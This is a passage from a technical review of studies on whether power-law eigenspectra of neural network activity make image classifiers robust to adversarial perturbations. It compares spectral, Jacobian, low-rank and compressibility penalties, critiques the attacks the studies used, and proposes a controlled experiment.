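| Convolutional | Penalize layer 3 only | Higher than ordinary training |
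| Convolutional | Penalize all three layers | About the same as penalizing layer 3 only |

In the fully connected network, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer was not enough for robustness. This is expected from the change of coordinates, since the final classifier can compensate for a rescaled layer. Penalizing every layer did improve robustness, even though the spectra of the earlier layers only moved towards 1/n without reaching it.

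Whitening shows that changing the spectrum can do harm, but greater sensitivity to perturbations explains the harm at least as well as the spectrum itself does. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it must amplify the low-variance directions. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening multiplies the response along it by 100, including any part caused by a perturbation. The next layer's weights could in principle undo this amplification, so the whitened network can represent everything that the ordinary one can, but training evidently did not undo it. Whitening also relied on a covariance matrix estimated from each batch, which added noise that the other networks did not have.

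Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which reduces sensitivity directly. These networks were more robust to attack than any with the spectral penalty, yet their spectra did not follow 1/n, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. Both penalties made the last layer's components depend on smoother and more global image features, so the spectral penalty may also have worked by lowering sensitivity. The paper maps how each eigenvalue changes with the pixels, but this does not measure how far a perturbation moves the activity.

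Against white noise, the spectral penalty came closer to matching the gradient penalty, and it did better than the gradient penalty in the convolutional network. This may be because the spectral penalty reduced the average amplification, which is what random noise tests, more than the maximum amplification.

Two details of the method favour the penalized networks. Nassar and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty and show the best one in their main results. Also, the iterated attack, as they write it, adds 0.01 times the raw gradient at each step instead of a step of fixed size, so it would be very weak against a network with small gradients. If the gradient at some pixel stayed at 0.01, for instance, 40 steps would change that pixel by only 0.004. The penalized networks also did better against the single-step attack, which avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the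 gradient, but a single-step attack is easier to withstand.

All of these networks had a target exponent of 1, so they cannot show whether 1 is the best value.

### The same penalty on CIFAR-10

In *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness*, Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024) applied the 1/n penalty to networks with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10, and examined both spectrum and sensitivity. They compared this penalty with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights (L2), a penalty on the hidden layer's Jacobian, and a hybrid method based on a local learning rule.

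Krotov and Hopfield's local rule trains the hidden layer without labels. For each image, the rule moves the most active unit's weights towards the image, moves one lower-ranked unit's weights away from it, and leaves the other units' weights unchanged. Ordinary training then fits a classifier to the hidden activity.

| Training | Spectrum of the hidden layer | Size of the Jacobian | Robustness to attack |
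|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not a power law | Highest | Low |
| 1/n penalty | Close to a power law | Intermediate | Low |
| Jacobian penalty | Steeper than ordinary, not a power law | Low | Higher |
| L2 penalty | Steeper still, not a power law | Lowest | Higher still |
| Local rule | Power law | Low | Highest |

The 1/n penalty changed the spectrum as intended but added no robustness to projected gradient descent or the single-step attack, and it made the network less robust to random noise. The L2 and Jacobian penalties added robustness without producing a power law. The local rule produced both a power law and robustness, but its smaller Jacobian better explains the robustness, because a power law alone did not help and a small Jacobian alone did.

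Both successful penalties also made the spectrum steeper than ordinary training did. Neither acts on the spectrum directly, so the steepening must have come from their effects on the weights and the Jacobian. The slightly larger exponents that Kong and colleagues found after adversarial training could have a similar cause, in which case lower sensitivity changed the spectrum, instead of the reverse.

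The 1/n penalty lowered the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian somewhat, but robustness did not improve. Holzhausen and colleagues suggest that the penalized layer folds the space of images more sharply, since its Jacobian changed abruptly from one point to the next. Another possible explanation is that the largest singular value rose while the norm fell. This can happen because the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a norm of 10. A layer with one singular value of 5 and 99 of 0.5 has a norm of only about 7, but its greatest amplification is five times as high.

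The evidence on sensitivity is also limited, because Holzhausen and colleagues mapped the Jacobian only around a single photograph, on a random plane through image space. They scored each network only on the images it classified correctly without perturbation, so every network started at 100%. But the hybrid network was the least accurate of the five, and a less accurate network may get only the easier images right, which may lie further from a class boundary.

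The results still conflict with those of Nassar and colleagues, who saw a clear gain with one hidden layer. The two experiments used different datasets and types of unit, and the CIFAR-10 network missed its target exponent by more than its designers expected. A gain that depends on such details is unlikely to come from the 1/n shape alone.

### Penalties on covariance and the Jacobian

Schaeffer and colleagues had tried a different pair of penalties in 2019, on their small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Their loss was

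$$L = -\sum_i y_i\log f_i(x) + c_1\,\|\mathrm{offdiag}\,h(x)h(x)^{\top}\|_F + c_2\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F$$

where h is the activity of the 1,000-unit penultimate layer and f is the network's output. The second term discourages pairs of units from being active together, which was meant to spread the activity over more dimensions. The third term was meant to make the network smoother. They used four strengths of each, including zero, and tested each network on 3,000 images perturbed by projected gradient descent.

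The text is inconsistent about whether the covariance penalty raises or lowers alpha. In one sentence, Schaeffer and colleagues expected the penalty to raise alpha and confirmed this. In the next sentence, and again in the conclusion, the penalty lowered alpha in all the networks. A decrease is also more plausible, because reducing the correlations between units generally spreads the variance more evenly.

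Alpha had no clear relation to accuracy under attack in these experiments. Networks with alpha below 1 were sometimes more robust and sometimes less robust than networks with alpha above 1. The most robust network had the weakest non-zero covariance penalty and no Jacobian penalty. These results count against a strong effect of alpha on robustness, at least in one small architecture.

The covariance penalty changes more than correlations, however. As the formula stands, it applies to each image separately, and its square is

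$$\Big(\sum_i h_i^2\Big)^2-\sum_i h_i^4$$

A network can reduce this by shrinking all its activity, or by responding to each image with only a few units. The eigenvalues became smaller overall, so at least some shrinking took place, but shrinking need not affect robustness.

The Jacobian penalty experiment cannot show the effect of lowering a network's sensitivity, because the penalty does not necessarily lower it. To save computation, Schaeffer and colleagues penalized the norm of the Jacobian's column sums instead of the norm of the whole matrix, and they warn that this makes them less confident in the result. Each column sum adds up one pixel's effects on all the outputs, so effects with opposite signs cancel. If the outputs are class probabilities, as the first term of the loss implies, they always add up to 1, so every column sum is zero and the penalty is zero for every network. If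 the outputs are unnormalized scores, a pixel that raises one score by 5 and lowers another by 5 adds nothing to the penalty. In both cases the network can stay as sensitive as before, which would explain why the penalty had no visible effect.

### Training for low rank

Other researchers have done the opposite of the 1/n penalty and concentrated the activity in fewer dimensions. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* that because dimension reduction often removes noise from data, a network with low-rank activity might ignore small perturbations.

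Their method adds a side branch to a chosen layer during training. The branch holds a matrix W of limited rank and an offset b, and the training loss gains two terms, averaged over images:

$$\|W^{\top}(a+b)-(a+b)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\,1-\|a\|\,\big|$$

Here a is the layer's activity for one image. The first term is small only if multiplying by W leaves the activity almost unchanged, which requires the activity to lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The second term keeps the activity's length at about 1, because otherwise the network could make the first term small by shrinking all activity towards zero. After each step, the algorithm replaces W with an approximation of W that has the permitted rank. All batches share the same W, so training pulls their activity towards the same subspace. The branch is discarded after training.

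Sanyal and colleagues applied this to ResNets on CIFAR-10, with a permitted rank of 100 in the penultimate layer. Clean accuracy was 95.4% for a ResNet-50 both with and without the penalty, so a loss of clean accuracy cannot confound the comparison. They attacked the networks directly, and also with perturbations computed on a standard network and transferred to the low-rank one. The table gives accuracy (%) for the ResNet-50 under 20-step l-infinity attacks:

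| Budget | Standard, direct attack | Low rank, direct attack | Low rank, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| 10/255 | 21.8 | 78.1 | 47.5 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 77.0 | 28.0 |
| 20/255 | 4.5 | 76.6 | 20.6 |

The transferred attack shows that most of the robustness measured by the direct attack is not real. An attacker with full access to a network could use any of the transferred perturbations, so the true robust accuracy is at most 56.8% at 8/255 and at most 20.6% at 20/255. The direct attack missed many successful perturbations. Accuracy under it also hardly changes as the budget more than doubles, which is another sign that it was failing to find perturbations that increase the loss. The penalty seems to have hidden the useful gradients. Sanyal and colleagues included transferred attacks in case this happened, but they still count the direct results as robustness.

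The figures for the smaller ResNet-18 are more believable, because direct attacks damaged it more than transferred ones did. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 26.7% with standard training, 31.3% with a low-rank penultimate layer and 37.6% with a second low-rank layer before the last block. A standard network should have almost no accuracy left at this perturbation size, as the reference network on RobustBench does, so the attack was weak for all three and the gains need to be tested with a stronger one.

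Two of the comparisons suggest that low rank alone does not explain the penalty's benefit. Sanyal and colleagues built a network with a linear bottleneck layer that forces the activity to have the same low rank, at the same place, as in the networks with the penalty. Half of its predictions failed at about the same noise level as in a standard network, while the networks with the penalty withstood about twice as much noise before reaching that failure rate. Projecting a trained standard network's activity onto a few dimensions did not make it robust either.

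The penalty made the low-rank networks less sensitive to attack, in that their penultimate-layer activity moved less, relative to its length, than that of standard networks. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's failure to training, where it multiplies the gradients that reach earlier layers and can cancel important directions before the network has learned which ones matter. Any robustness the penalty added may therefore come from how it guided learning, with the lower rank as a by-product.

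### Low rank can also make a network more fragile

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that concentrating a network's weights in a few directions makes it easier to attack. They studied networks that are easy to compress, either because a few neurons account for most of the weights' total magnitude or because a few singular values dominate each weight matrix. The spectrum here is therefore of the weights rather than the activity.

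A single linear layer illustrates the mechanism. Suppose its input has 100 independent directions, each with variance 1. One version of the layer has a gain of 1 in every direction. A compressible version has a gain of 5 in four directions and 0 in the rest. The sum of squared gains is 100 in both, so the size of the weights and the total variance of the activity are the same. A random perturbation also moves the activity about the same distance in both. But the largest singular value is 1 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the worst-case perturbation of a given size moves the activity five times as far in the second. The participation ratio of the activity is 100 in the first version and 4 in the second.

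A lower-dimensional layer can thus be more sensitive to attack than a higher-dimensional one of the same overall size. For matrices in general, Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper limit:

$$\sigma_1 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of dominant singular values, ε is the share of the total that lies outside them, and s measures how unequal they are. The limit rises as the weights concentrate in fewer directions (smaller k and ε) or as the dominant singular values become less equal (larger s). Many penalties that make a network compressible also shrink its weights, and the two changes have opposite effects on robustness, so the distinction between k, ε and s and the Frobenius norm of the weights matters in practice.

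To isolate the first effect, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They held the Frobenius norm fixed and added a penalty that concentrated the singular values. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more with the dominant singular directions and moved the hidden activity further relative to its length, as the mechanism predicts. The effect also appeared in fully connected networks and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and concentrating weight in a few neurons caused the same harm in vision transformers. The attack was AutoPGD, a component of AutoAttack.

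Adversarial training with half of each batch perturbed, at the usual budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks remained less robust than the others by a similar relative amount. The main results for adversarial training are for networks in which a few neurons dominate. A ResNet-18 made compressible on CIFAR-100 also stayed more vulnerable when Barsbey and colleagues froze its hidden layers and trained a new classifier for CIFAR-10.

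Another comparison separates the shape of the weight spectrum from its size. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights in a few directions made networks easier to attack one image at a time. Concentrating the weights also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different images. The dominant directions provide such a pattern because they amplify the same change in any image.

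These experiments come close to a clean test because they control overall size, track sensitivity and use a reasonably strong attack. But the property they vary affects robustness by raising the largest singular value, so they confirm that sensitivity matters but do not show that the spectrum has a separate effect. They also do not establish what happens to the eigenspectrum of a trained network's activity. Together with the low-rank experiments, they show that robustness can either rise or fall when dimension is lowered.

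### Learning rules that change several things at once

Two studies trained networks one layer at a time and found faster spectral decay alongside greater robustness. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, each layer learned to classify MNIST digits through its own fixed random classifier. The decay exponent, which covers only the first ten components, rose with depth, as did resistance to Gaussian noise and to a single-step attack.

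*Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* added each perturbation to the direct input of the layer being tested rather than to the image, which makes layers harder to compare. A perturbation of 1 per unit is large if the incoming activity is about 1 and small if it is about 10, so deeper layers could appear more robust only because their inputs were larger.

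In the first three layers, accuracy under Gaussian noise and the exponent were related almost perfectly linearly (R² above 0.99). But the points come from the same network at different noise levels, and stronger noise lowered both quantities, so they would fall together even if neither affected the other. Under the single-step attack, the relation was no longer monotonic. Without any attack, the exponent kept rising through the deeper layers while accuracy levelled off after the second layer. Depth, the scale of the activity and the exponent all changed together, and no experiment varied the exponent alone.

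The geometry-aware method in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* controls the arrangement of the classes explicitly. Each layer minimizes

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-a\right| + \beta\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

where d_F is the squared distance between responses to images of different classes, d_B is the squared distance between responses to images of the same class, a is a chosen target for their ratio, and the last term is the usual classification loss. Training fixes each layer before starting on the next. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and learned MNIST or a greyscale version of CIFAR-10.

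Over ten runs, these networks lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones under a single-step attack and under Gaussian noise, especially in the deeper layers. The tails of their spectra also decayed faster, and their effective rank declined from layer to layer. But the loss has no term for the spectrum. It draws images of one class together relative to images of other classes, so a perturbation has to move the activity a greater share of the way towards another class. This alone could produce the robustness and, by removing variation within classes, the steeper spectrum. A single-step attack is also a weak test of these networks because their units flatten out at high activity, where the gradient can almost vanish.

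A regularizer from 2024 makes the role of sensitivity explicit. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, began with a lower limit on the distance from an image x to the nearest adversarial example:

$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\|h(x)\|}{\max_{x'}\sigma_1(J(x'))}$$

Here h is the activity of the penultimate layer, σ₁(J) is the largest singular value of its Jacobian, and the maximum is taken over all images x′ within a chosen radius of x. The number c measures how closely h aligns with the direction that favors the correct class over the wrong one. If c is 0.1, h has length 10 and the maximum of σ₁(J) is 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can succeed.

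Controlling the Jacobian's largest singular value directly takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues penalized the squares of the largest singular values of the hidden layers' weights instead. The product of these values is an upper bound on that of the Jacobian. They left the final classifier out of the penalty because they wanted the hidden layers to stay robust when someone trains a new classifier on top.

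The experiments tested this on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units and ten random seeds. The penalty increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example more than a similar penalty that included the final layer did, and it reduced accuracy less. The advantage remained when a newly trained classifier replaced the original. The attack uses only the network's predictions, so hidden gradients cannot explain the gain, although this kind of search may miss the nearest adversarial example.

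A penalty of this kind added little robustness to the seven-layer networks of Roth and colleagues, perhaps because the bound is much looser there than in a network with a single hidden layer. "Spectral" in the method's name refers to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, not to the eigenspectrum of the activity. The penalty is designed to lower sensitivity, which explains its gains regardless of what happens to that eigenspectrum.

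### Adversarial training with the spectrum held fixed

These experiments all test whether changing the spectrum is sufficient to make a network robust, but not whether adversarial training has to change the spectrum to achieve robustness. Testing that would require training a network adversarially while keeping the spectrum of its activity at the shape it has after standard training.

The procedure could build on the penalty of Nassar and colleagues. The experimenter would first train a standard network and record the normalized eigenvalues of several layers on a fixed set of clean images. A second network would then undergo adversarial training with a penalty that draws each layer's spectrum towards the recorded one and leaves the overall size of the activity free. Because any strong penalty may interfere with training, a third network would need the same penalty with a different target,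 the spectrum of an ordinary adversarially trained network. Adding two networks with standard training completes the design:

| | Target: standard spectrum | Target: robust spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Fragile, as usual | Robust only if the spectrum is sufficient |
| Adversarial training | Less robust if the spectral change is necessary | Robust, as usual |

If adversarial training produced the same robust accuracy with either target, the change in the spectrum would be a by-product. If robust accuracy fell with the standard target but not with the robust one, the change would contribute to robustness, and measurements of the Jacobian could show whether it did so by lowering sensitivity. Each condition would need several random seeds and an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack, and clean accuracy would need to be similar across conditions.

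The main difficulty is choosing which layers to penalize. The 512-unit penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 is small enough for the penalty, but the final classifier can undo a change in that layer's spectrum, so robustness would probably survive and we would learn little about how training works. Early layers are more informative because Kong and colleagues found the increase in alpha there. However, the first stage of a ResNet-50 has over 800,000 units, and the method needs batches at least as large as the layer. Averaging each filter's map over its positions would make the problem manageable, but the penalty would then control only part of the spectrum. The increase in alpha that the penalty must prevent is also small in early layers, so the experiment would need many runs to distinguish a small contribution to robustness from none.
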